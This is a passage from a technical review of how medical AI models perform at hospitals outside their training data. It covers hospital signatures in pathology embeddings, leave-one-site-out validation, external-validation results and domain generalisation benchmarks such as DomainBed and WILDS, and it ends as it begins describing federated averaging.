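If one group of numbers in an embedding describes the stain and another describes the tumour, a classifier can give the first group no weight. De Jong and colleagues consider this objection but doubt that stain and tumour information separate cleanly, because patients as well as stains differ between centres.

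Their error analysis offers some support. They classified patches by a vote among the nearest neighbours and examined the errors for breast and colon cancer, the two cancers that all five centres had supplied. If the centre played no part, about one in five of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% for the closest neighbours. This shows that the errors came from same-centre images, but part of the result is expected because when nearly all of a patch's neighbours come from its own centre, nearly all the votes do too, whether right or wrong.

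A vote among neighbours also uses every number in the embedding, whereas logistic regression can learn to ignore some of them. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression was more likely to misclassify the patches that the neighbour vote got wrong because of the centre. Both methods may have relied on the centre, or some patches may show too little tissue for any method to classify.

An experiment that varies the link between hospital and diagnosis is more convincing. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, did this with six foundation models and four diagnostic tasks, using slides from two centres for each task. They kept the number of training slides fixed and strengthened the link in steps, from no link to a training set in which each diagnosis came from only one centre. The test slides never had such a link, so a classifier that ignored the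 centre should have done about equally well at every step. Instead, accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link grew stronger. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on breast cancer subtypes even with a strong link, and their embeddings grouped slides least by centre.

Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat, a widely used batch correction method. It lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations and raised it in 14. One likely reason is that when each diagnosis comes mostly from one hospital, removing the differences between hospitals can also remove some of the differences between diagnoses.

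Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 models and found that those with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test images came from centres in the training data. They were weaker at unseen centres, at 0.64 to 0.85, because accuracy there also depends on how well the classifier generalises to new images.

Both experiments created the link on purpose. A classifier has less to exploit when the link is weak. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, collected 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals and held out each hospital in turn. Between 29% and 37% of the slides were malignant at four hospitals, and 49% at the fifth. Ranking the slides by their hospital's prevalence alone would give an AUC of only 0.56.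 Subtracting each hospital's average embedding from its slides raised the mean AUC at the held-out hospitals from 0.820 to 0.827 for the researchers' own classifier, a change small enough to be chance (95% interval −0.0015 to +0.0157). Either the classifier made little use of the differences between the hospitals' averages, or using them did little harm.

Other results also show a difference between encoding a signature and using it for prediction. In Ebbert and Della Corte's comparison, slides were easiest to identify from HistoEncoder's embeddings, but those embeddings also gave the highest accuracy on slides left out of training (59.7%, against 47.2% for Virchow2). However, HistoEncoder had the advantage of pretraining on prostate tissue, and the comparison used only nine slides. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes in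 staining and scanning, reports encouraging robustness for several foundation models, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

The hospital signature in an embedding is therefore a vulnerability, and how much harm it causes depends largely on the labelled slides used to train the classifier. A developer who uses a foundation model to train a classifier on cancers from one hospital and healthy tissue from another can recreate the prevalence shortcut, even if the pretraining slides came from many hospitals.

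### Fine-tuning the signature away

Two groups have since tried to remove the signature by adjusting the foundation models themselves. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported that fine-tuning ten models raised their average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches clustered partly by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer. Afterwards, they clustered largely by the presence of cancer and hardly at all by hospital. None of the Camelyon hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to unseen sites.

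Filiot and colleagues released two of the adapted models but, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), did not describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. In November, that paper presented an open method called SPECTRA. Its training data come from one set of tissue samples, which a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, giving 91 versions of the same 16,278 locations. The model receives a patch from one version and has to find the same location among 900 patches from another. All 900 share a stain and a scanner, so the model has to match the tissue instead. SPECTRA trains small add-ons amounting to less than 5% of the original model's parameters. It raised the PathoROB score of all seven models tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, but the developers also used that score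 to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates the gains.

What did this cost in accuracy? On average, very little. Filiot and colleagues report "no observed trade-off", and their average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. SPECTRA raised the average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. But some individual results got worse:

| Method | Model | Measure | Before | After |
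|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filiot and colleagues | H0-mini | Patch classification score | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| Filiot and colleagues | UNI2-h | Patch classification score | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Filiot and colleagues | UNI2-h | AUC for HER2 status in breast cancer | 0.666 | 0.638 |

With SPECTRA, calibration worsened for four of the seven models. The most consistent loss was on TCGA-uniform, a classification test built from TCGA images, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points in those 20.

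In TCGA, each source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the source can work out the cancer. The points lost after fine-tuning may have come from that shortcut, in which case the adapted models are better than their scores suggest. Fine-tuning may also have erased real information about the tissue. SPECTRA's developers say their experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing classifiers built on the original and adapted models, at hospitals that supplied none of the labelled training slides, would help to distinguish them.

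## How accuracy changes at hospitals left out of training

A hospital signature matters to patients only if it makes predictions worse where the model is used. Developers with data from several hospitals can check for this before release with a leave-one-site-out test. In published tests, some models lost almost no accuracy at the left-out hospital, while others fell close to chance.

### The leave-one-site-out test

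With five hospitals, the test works like this:

1. Set aside every case from hospital 1.
2. Build a model on the other four hospitals' cases, repeating every step that uses data, including the choice of inputs, the tuning and the choice of threshold.
3. Measure the model's AUC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration at hospital 1.
4. Put hospital 1 back, set aside hospital 2, and carry on until each hospital has had its turn.

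The developers then train the model they will release on all five hospitals' cases, so the test evaluates their way of building models, not that exact model. Statisticians call this procedure internal-external cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, recommends it over a single split between development and test hospitals because it uses every case to build the final model and shows the differences between hospitals. It is easy to get step 2 wrong by choosing the inputs using all five hospitals before leaving any out. Hospital 1 has then already influenced the model and is no longer unseen.

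*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out whole sources for testing. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated performance at new sources, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out whole sources gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more.

### Why a few hospitals give a wide range

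A study of kidney injury in sepsis, *Prediction of severe sepsis-associated acute kidney injury incorporating immune-inflammatory profiles*, reports AUCs of 0.884, 0.875, 0.951, 0.887 and 0.904 at five centres left out in turn. The mean is 0.900, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.863 to 0.938. That interval describes the average over centres like these. A sixth hospital that is thinking of installing the model needs a range for a single new centre, called a prediction interval. If k centres have a mean AUC of m and a standard deviation of s, a simple version is

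m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a multiplier that grows as k shrinks. Here s is 0.030 and t is 2.78, so the range for the sixth hospital is 0.81 to 0.99.

*Multimodal deep learning for acute myocardial infarction detection from 12-lead electrocardiogram* reports AUCs of 0.801, 0.849 and 0.819 at three hospitals left out in turn. These results are closer together than the five above (s is 0.024), but the range for a fourth hospital is wider, at 0.70 to 0.94, mainly because t rises to 4.30 with only three hospitals. With thirty hospitals and the same mean and spread, the range would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.87.

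The formula treats all of the spread as real differences between hospitals, but some of it is chance, because each hospital's result comes from a limited number of patients. A random-effects meta-analysis separates the real differences from chance. It usually still assumes that true performance follows a bell curve across hospitals, and *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* warns that prediction intervals may be unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

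The range also covers only hospitals like those in the data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of heart-risk models, notes that testing a model on left-out centres gives no guarantee for kinds of care or patients that none of the centres represent. Small hospitals can be excluded for practical reasons. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, a study of emergency abdominal surgery, used only the seven of its 11 centres that had at least 50 patients, to keep the estimates stable.

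### How large the loss usually is

Many imaging models have never been tested on external data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies of diagnostic AI published since 2022 that reported both internal and external results. They screened 318 records, rejected 211 for lacking external validation, and included six studies, all on CT or MRI.

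Suleman and colleagues report a median AUC loss of about 0.03, but only four of the six studies gave an AUC for both internal and external data. Specificity could fall much further. A detector of neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% internally, 86% externally), while its specificity dropped from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients. An earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, which they cite, is less reassuring. It found that 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC.

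Suleman and colleagues attribute smaller losses in accuracy to training at several centres, but their six studies only weakly support this. The AUC of one multicentre model, for prostate cancer, fell from 0.95 to 0.91, as large a loss as any of the four.

### Models trained at one hospital

The biggest losses come from models that learned from a single source. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, researchers trained seven network architectures on each of four public X-ray collections, making 28 models, and tested every model on all four. There was no pooling. Averaged over the seven architectures, the AUCs were:

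| Trained at | Stanford | Boston | NIH | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Boston | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Spain | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Many of these external scores are barely above chance, which is worse than expected from the results of Zech and colleagues and of Chapagai and colleagues. The study's data preparation may explain some of the loss. The researchers had to map four sets of labels onto six shared ones, and some labels were rare. The Spanish collection had only 48 images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so its test set would have held about five.

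Architecture affected accuracy unpredictably. The seven networks trained at Stanford had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.85 there and between 0.54 and 0.88 in Spain. The network that did best in Spain ranked fifth at Stanford, so a developer who had only the Stanford scores would not have chosen it. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Models that use health records can do just as badly at a new hospital, even one in the same city. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) used records to predict which critically ill patients would survive on continuous dialysis, a slower form of kidney replacement for people too unstable for the usual kind. A model trained only at UCLA had an AUC of 0.835 on other UCLA patients and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, which is also in Los Angeles.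 Missing inputs may explain part of the gap, because some of the model's features were not available at Cedars-Sinai and the researchers filled them in with estimates. Prevalence can't explain it, because about 52% of patients in both test sets had a good outcome.

They also trained a model on both hospitals' patients, using only the inputs the hospitals shared. Its AUC was 0.770 at UCLA and 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai. Pooling helped at Cedars-Sinai, but Cedars-Sinai was now a training site, and they didn't test the pooled model at a third hospital. The study's headline AUC of 0.848, which is higher than the figure for either hospital, comes from a test set that also included UCLA patients who never had the treatment.

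### Models trained at several hospitals

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive-care predictions, defines the loss as the AUC at the new hospital minus the AUC at the training hospital. This is easy to calculate, but it compares different patients, and some hospitals have harder cases. Testing models trained with and without a hospital's data at that same hospital better isolates the effect of leaving it out.

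The three-hospital ECG study tested a model that detects heart attacks at each hospital, both with and without that hospital's data in training. At SKAS, the AUC fell from 0.822 to 0.801 when the hospital was left out, a drop of 0.021. The drop was 0.032 at the second hospital and 0.004 at the third. Comparing the 0.801 with the overall AUC of 0.848 when all three hospitals contributed would give a drop of 0.047, but part of that gap was present at SKAS even when its data were included. The same-hospital drops are also slightly too high as a measure of unfamiliarity, because leaving out a hospital leaves less data to train on.

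The largest test of pooled models is the FeTS challenge, in which 41 models outlined brain tumours on MRI scans from 32 institutions on six continents (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*). The developers had trained the models on a public set of 1,251 cases pooled from 23 sites. The organisers sent the models to the institutions, where the 2,625 test cases stayed. Twenty-four of the 32 institutions had contributed no training data.

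The main measure was the Dice score, twice the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by their combined size. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 90 have a score of 0.9. Experts who outline the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, so a large and varied pool can produce models that work well at many new hospitals. But most models did noticeably worse at several institutions, including numbers 10, 11, 16 and 30. Weak results were most common for the tumour core and for the enhancing tumour, the part that lights up after an injection of contrast dye. Scores varied much more between institutions than between the best models, so choosing a different top model would not have fixed the low scores at a weak site.

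Even the top-ranked model failed on individual cases, both at institutions that had supplied training data and at those that had not. In the scans that Zenk and colleagues could inspect, it labelled changes from another disease as swelling around the tumour and missed small bright spots separate from the main mass. Some scans are evidently hard wherever they come from, so a hospital cannot assume it is safe just because it contributed training data. The organisers could not explain why particular sites did badly, because they had little information about the scanners and patients there.

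Among 1,201 patients whose scans the organisers could check, 125 had reference outlines with major errors, such as being empty or very noisy. Removing those cases hardly changed the results. The reference outlines may still have made the models look better than they are, because many institutions had produced them by correcting the output of older models, which had learned from the same family of public data as the models under test.

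### Where performance held

In *ActiTect*, Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026) use a wrist-worn motion sensor to detect REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams and which often precedes Parkinson's disease. They first trained a model on 78 people at one German site, where its cross-validation AUC was 0.96. The AUC was then 0.86 on 31 new people from the same site, 0.84 in Oxford and 0.94 in Denmark. Most of the drop appeared at the original site, which suggests that the cross-validation score was too optimistic. The Danish result is uncertain because that group included only three healthy people.

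When Bertram and colleagues pooled the datasets and left each out of training in turn, the AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.89. All the sites used the same sensor with the same settings, and the software corrected each sensor's calibration errors. Shared equipment alone was not enough for a model to transfer well, because an earlier published model did not transfer well across the same groups. They also tried a different sensor, but that dataset had only three people with the disorder, and the paper gives two different counts of how many of them the model found.

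In Oxford, the pooled model did worse than the single-site model. Its AUC was only slightly lower (0.82 against 0.84), but the gap in balanced accuracy was larger (0.73 against 0.81). The pooled model's probabilities were less well calibrated, so the cut-off between positive and negative fell in a worse place.

A model also transferred well between two Boston hospitals. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one hospital's records and tested it on the other's, in both directions. The AUCs were 0.927 and 0.968, compared with 0.968 in cross-validation on both hospitals together. But the task was easy. The model had to decide whether a doctor's note affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure, and its strongest clues were the phrase "congestive heart failure" and its abbreviation, which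 mean the same thing in both hospitals. The annotators also followed one written procedure for all the notes, and about 30% of the notes from each hospital were positive. At UCLA and Cedars-Sinai, by contrast, the model had to predict the future from inputs that one hospital did not fully have.

Signals that vary between sites are a poor basis for a model. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a review, lists several brain-scan and EEG models that kept their accuracy on outside data, but one speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of recordings left out of training.

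Accuracy can fall at a left-out hospital even when all the hospitals follow the same procedures. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* covers seven hospitals in the Chinese province of Sichuan that shared a surveillance protocol, a laboratory workflow and a study period. The average AUC of a model for identifying the cause of respiratory infections fell from 0.770 to 0.684 when researchers tested it on each hospital in turn, leaving that hospital out of training. The model's F1 score was 2.8 times as high at the best hospital as at the worst.

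### A good AUC with a useless threshold

Most of these results are AUCs, which do not depend on the threshold. In the four-collection X-ray study, the researchers chose thresholds at the training source and kept them everywhere else, as a hospital without labelled cases of its own would have to. A ResNet101 network trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.913 there and 0.895 in Spain, but its specificity fell from 84% to 9%. Averaged over the six labels, it flagged 91% of the people in Spain who did not have the finding.

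Thresholds can also fail by missing most cases. *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* describes a test for mouth cancer based on small RNA molecules in tissue. When the largest dataset was left out of training, the model had an AUC of 0.81 on it but detected only 43 of its 285 cancers. Leaving out that dataset removed most of the training data, which probably made the threshold worse.

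A threshold can also become useless without any change in sensitivity or specificity, if the disease is rarer at the new hospital. Suppose both are 90% everywhere. In 1,000 patients, the alarms would be:

| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 306 of 340 | 66 of 660 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16% |
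| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

The prevalences in the top and bottom rows are close to those of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH in Zech and colleagues' study. Although the model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, doctors would learn to trust its alarms at Mount Sinai and ignore them at NIH.

This problem would also arise if the sleep-disorder model were used for general screening. Between 61% and 79% of the people in its development groups had the disorder, compared with about 2% of the general population. At 2%, even with 90% sensitivity and specificity, about five out of six positive results would be false. Bertram and colleagues therefore suggest using a questionnaire first and giving the sensor only to people it identifies as higher risk.

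## Training methods meant to work at unseen sites

A leave-one-site-out test measures how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital. Researchers have spent more than a decade developing training methods meant to reduce this loss, but none of them consistently beat ordinary pooled training in the two benchmarks that became standard for comparing them.

### The domain generalization problem

Machine-learning researchers call a source of data a "domain", and they call the task of building a model for a new domain "domain generalization". The developers have labelled cases from several training sites and know which site each case came from. They have no data from the new site, not even unlabelled images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that developers in this position have to assume that something stays the same at every site, including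 the new one. The methods differ in what they assume stays the same.

Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be a model's average loss at three training hospitals. The loss is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the recorded label. If the hospitals supply shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ of the cases, ordinary pooled training minimises

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It ignores which hospital a case came from and assumes that future cases will come from the same mixture. If recognising the hospital lowers R, training favours models that do so, as it did with the pneumonia networks.

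In those X-rays, the hospital added real information because a shadow alone did not settle the diagnosis. ERM can learn a shortcut even when the shortcut adds none. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained classifiers to separate the first five handwritten digits from the other five, and gave each image a number representing its background colour. The digits alone were enough to separate the two classes, but the more closely the colour matched the class in training, the worse the classifier did when the researchers reversed the match. One reason is that the colour correctly sorts most of the training images, so the classifier needs only a small adjustment to fit the few exceptions.

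### Four alternatives to ordinary training

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on whichever hospital the model serves worst. It minimises

max(R₁, R₂, R₃)

If the highest loss among the three hospitals is 0.3, no new mixture of their patients can have an average loss above 0.3. Group DRO assumes that the new site is such a mixture. A fourth hospital with an unfamiliar scanner is not such a mixture, so its loss can exceed 0.3. Group DRO can also fail within the pool if one hospital's labels are unreliable, because that hospital's loss stays high whatever the network learns, and training keeps concentrating on it.

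CORAL and DANN both assume that useful features have the same distribution at every site. The features here are the numbers in the network's last layer before the prediction. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, minimises

R + λ × (differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the features)

where the covariances describe how the features vary together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) adds a second network, which learns to name the hospital from the features. The main network minimises

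R − λ × (loss of the hospital classifier)

so it gains by making the hospital harder to recognise. If DANN succeeds completely, the hospital classifier can only guess. Both methods break down when the features ought to differ between hospitals, for example because one hospital has more disease.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, allows the distribution of features to vary. It assumes instead that patients with the same features have the same probability of disease everywhere. The method looks for features on which one final classifier is the best possible choice at every training hospital, by minimising

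R + λ × (how far the shared classifier is from the best one for each hospital)

This assumption fails when hospitals label the same image differently or when prevalence shifts. In the earlier example, the share of patients with the shadow who had pneumonia rose from 47% to 67% as prevalence increased. No single classifier based on the shadow is best at both prevalence levels, so a strict version of IRM would discard the shadow, even though pneumonia looks the same everywhere.

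### When the disease gives away the hospital

Suppose that hospital A has 500 sick patients in every 1,000 and hospital B has 100. The network has found a perfect feature, present in every sick patient and absent in every healthy one:

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 500 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

The feature diagnoses all 2,000 patients correctly. It also predicts the hospital correctly for 70% of them, because guessing hospital A when the feature is present and hospital B when it is absent is right 1,400 times. CORAL and DANN therefore penalise the feature, although it is unrelated to scanners or staining.

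To avoid the penalty entirely, the network would have to flag the same number of patients at each hospital. Whatever that number is, it would make at least 400 mistakes, because A has 400 more sick patients than B. If it flags 300 at each, for example, it misses at least 200 sick patients at A and flags at least 200 healthy ones at B. In practice λ is finite, so training compromises between accuracy and hiding which hospital a patient came from.

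In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) penalise information about the site, but warn that this can suppress subtle signs of disease that are correlated with the site. To limit this, they also reward information about the label and train the network to give consistent features when they artificially change an image's style.

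A better rule is to compare sick patients across hospitals, and healthy patients separately. The perfect feature passes this test, since every sick patient has it at both hospitals and no healthy patient does. A variant of DANN works this way. Yi and colleagues proved that matching the distribution of outputs within each group protects a model when the link between hospital and diagnosis changes. They also show that matching the overall distribution across hospitals does not guarantee this protection. But the comparison needs both sick and healthy patients from every source, so it would have been impossible with the two mammography collections that supplied only abnormal images.

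### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had developed dozens of such methods and tested them on different datasets with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with nine methods (including ERM) and seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, leaving out each domain in turn. On average, ERM correctly classified 67.0% of images from the left-out domains, and the other eight methods 65.5% to 67.2%. On photographs from camera traps at four locations, ERM scored 47.2% and the others 46.1% to 49.3%.

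ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Specialised methods may therefore have looked better in earlier work partly because they were compared with a weak version of ERM.

None of DomainBed's datasets was medical. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with differences that arise in real use. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains about 450,000 small patches from 50 lymph-node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, developers use the fourth to choose a model, and the fifth, whose slides look the most distinctive, is used for testing. Half of the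 patches at each hospital show tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Koh and colleagues trained each method ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets:

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
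|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

The spread is so large that ten runs are not enough to distinguish Group DRO from ERM at the fifth hospital. CORAL's deficit of almost 11 points is too large to attribute to the choice of seeds. Differences in prevalence cannot explain it either, because every hospital has the same share of tumour patches.

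The drop from the training hospitals to the fifth is partly an artefact, because the "training hospitals" column uses new patches from the same slides the network learned from. Harder slides at the fifth hospital don't fully explain the drop either. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a far larger gain than any of the specialised methods gave.

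The camera-trap dataset in WILDS tests whether more training sites would solve the problem. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 traps, of which 243 are for training and 48 for the final test. The score is F1 averaged over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. ERM scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training traps and 31.0 on photographs from the unseen ones. At the unseen traps, CORAL scored 32.8, Group DRO 23.9 and IRM 15.1. Each trap has its own background and its own regular animals, and the network probably learned to associate particular species with particular places.

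IRM's poor result may not be a fair test of the idea behind it. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual way of calculating IRM's penalty is biased when a site has few images, and half of the camera traps had fewer than about 200.

### Choosing a model without data from the target site

Every method has settings to choose, such as λ, the learning rate and when to stop training. A developer normally tries many combinations and keeps the model that does best on held-out cases. Cases from an unseen site aren't available, so the held-out cases must come from elsewhere. If they come from the training sites, a shortcut that helps the model in training also raises its score on the held-out cases. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high accuracy on such cases often did badly at the test site, and attributes this to shortcuts shared by the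 training and held-out cases.

Koh and colleagues compared two ways of selecting an ERM model on Camelyon17. Selecting on patches from the training hospitals gave 98.7% accuracy at those hospitals and 65.8% at the fifth hospital. Selecting on a separate fourth hospital gave 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth. This helped, but accuracy at the fourth hospital did not reliably predict accuracy at the fifth. IRM and CORAL both beat ERM at the fourth hospital but did worse than ERM at the fifth. Training runs that differed only in random seed and had similar accuracy at the fourth hospital also had very different accuracy at the fifth.

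DomainBed has an even clearer case in a dataset of coloured digits. The colour helps to predict the label, but how well it does so depends on the domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the models in three ways, with these average accuracies at the left-out domains:

| Data used to choose the model | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
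| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's advantage of almost 12 points appears only in the last row, which uses data a developer would not have. The search produced IRM models that relied less on colour, but the first two selection methods did not pick them. Leaving out whole domains is the better way to estimate performance at a new hospital, but it was the worst way to choose a model here. Over all seven datasets, it also gave lower scores than using held-out images from the training domains, although most of the gap for ERM came from the coloured digits.

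Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its developers say how to choose its settings. They also want developers to clearly label any result chosen with test-site data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training from scratch still fails at unseen hospitals in Camelyon17. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the experiment with the same type of network and selects the model using data from the training hospitals. Accuracy was 96.6% at the training hospitals, 78.7% at one left-out hospital and 67.3% at the other.

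In *HypCBC*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026) trained only a small classifier on top of features from DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network. With ERM, the AUC at the fifth hospital was 0.983. Group DRO, CORAL, DANN and IRM all came within 0.002 of that, so the special objectives made almost no difference with these features. WILDS reports accuracy instead of AUC, so the 0.983 is not directly comparable with the original 70.3%.

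Good pretrained features were not always enough. Di Salvo and colleagues also trained classifiers to grade diabetic eye disease, using photographs from two datasets, and tested them on a third with different cameras, patients and grading rules. ERM had an AUC of 0.784, CORAL 0.793, DANN 0.781, Group DRO 0.775 and IRM 0.756. Their own method reached 0.805. It trains the main classifier to agree with a second one that receives only two numbers per image, which leave little room for information about the site.

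Other recent work also reports gains:

- *All Centers Are at most a Few Tokens Apart* (2025) trains a network to imitate a larger one, using learned prompts meant to suit every hospital. With different Camelyon17 hospitals left out in turn, mean accuracy rose by up to 2.59%.
- *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes the hospital's effect in the model instead of trying to remove it. This gave the best accuracy at left-out Camelyon17 hospitals among the methods compared, all of which used the same small network.
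- Pei and colleagues report beating existing methods on both Camelyon17 and the WILDS camera traps.

The studies used different networks, hospitals and measures, so their results do not show which method is best. Each study also found its own method best in its own comparison, as was the case before DomainBed.

### Why no method consistently won

The methods suit different kinds of shift, and developers seldom know which kind a new site will have. Group DRO, for example, was designed to improve accuracy for the worst-served group when every group appears in the training data. A WILDS dataset of online comments tests this, and Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on it from 56.0% to 70.0%. It did not help at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, where the slides looked unlike those in training.

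Having too few training sites may be part of the explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues note that three or four training domains can hardly represent the range of possible ones. A feature may look stable across three hospitals by chance and then change at a fourth. But the specialised methods also brought little or no benefit with 243 camera traps, so a shortage of sites cannot be the whole explanation. Even plentiful unlabelled data from the target site may not be enough. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports only limited success for methods that use unlabelled data.

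Knowing how the sites differ is more useful than a general rule about invariance. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same Camelyon17 slides in which randomly varying the stain colours during training closed the performance gap between hospitals. Those researchers knew that staining was the main difference. The method would not help with differences in patients or labelling habits.

If each method suits a particular shift, a developer might be able to learn which one to use. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) built many datasets with known amounts of each kind of shift, recorded how five training methods performed on them, and trained a selector to recommend a method from a dataset's properties. On new datasets, using the recommended method gave fewer errors in the worst-served group than always using any one method. However, the test sets were balanced mixtures of groups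 defined by labels and known attributes, and a new hospital can differ in ways that the attributes recorded in the training data don't cover.

### Whether the benchmarks reward the wrong thing

Supporters of these methods reply that the benchmarks cannot show how valuable the methods are. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ERM's strong scores do not justify its reliance on shortcuts, and may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantially better method. The methods are also meant for the worst case, while benchmarks mostly report averages. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the overall average hid large groups of images, including chest X-rays and Camelyon17 patches, on which models with better internal accuracy did worse.

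The design of Camelyon17-WILDS supports part of this reply. Half of the patches at every hospital show tumour, so knowing the hospital doesn't help a model predict the diagnosis. The prevalence shortcut that inflated the pneumonia scores is therefore absent, and protecting against it brings no benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the datasets they used. Some of these datasets involve training a network on photographs and testing it on cartoons, although anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

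These objections weaken the case against the methods, but they do not show that the methods work at an unseen hospital. The two clearest successes, with coloured digits and online comments, both involved a strong shortcut, as the supporters would expect. However, IRM's advantage on the coloured digits depended on choosing the model with data from the test domain, and the training data for the online comments contained every group that the test measured.

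## Federated training and hospitals outside the federation

Most domain generalization methods assume that the developers hold every training hospital's cases in one place, which privacy law and hospital policy often forbid. Federated training leaves the records at each hospital and sends an unfinished model back and forth until it has learned from every participating hospital's cases. The FeTS organisers, by contrast, sent hospitals finished models for testing. The participants in federated training are together called a federation.

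### Federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats four steps for many rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own cases, for one or more passes.
3. Each hospital sends back the model's new parameters, but no patient data.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving each hospital influence in proportion to its number of cases.

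If three hospitals have N₁, N₂ and N₃ of the N cases, and their local training produces parameters W₁, W₂ and W₃, the new shared parameters are

W = (N₁/N)W₁ + (N₂/N)W₂ + (N₃/N)W₃

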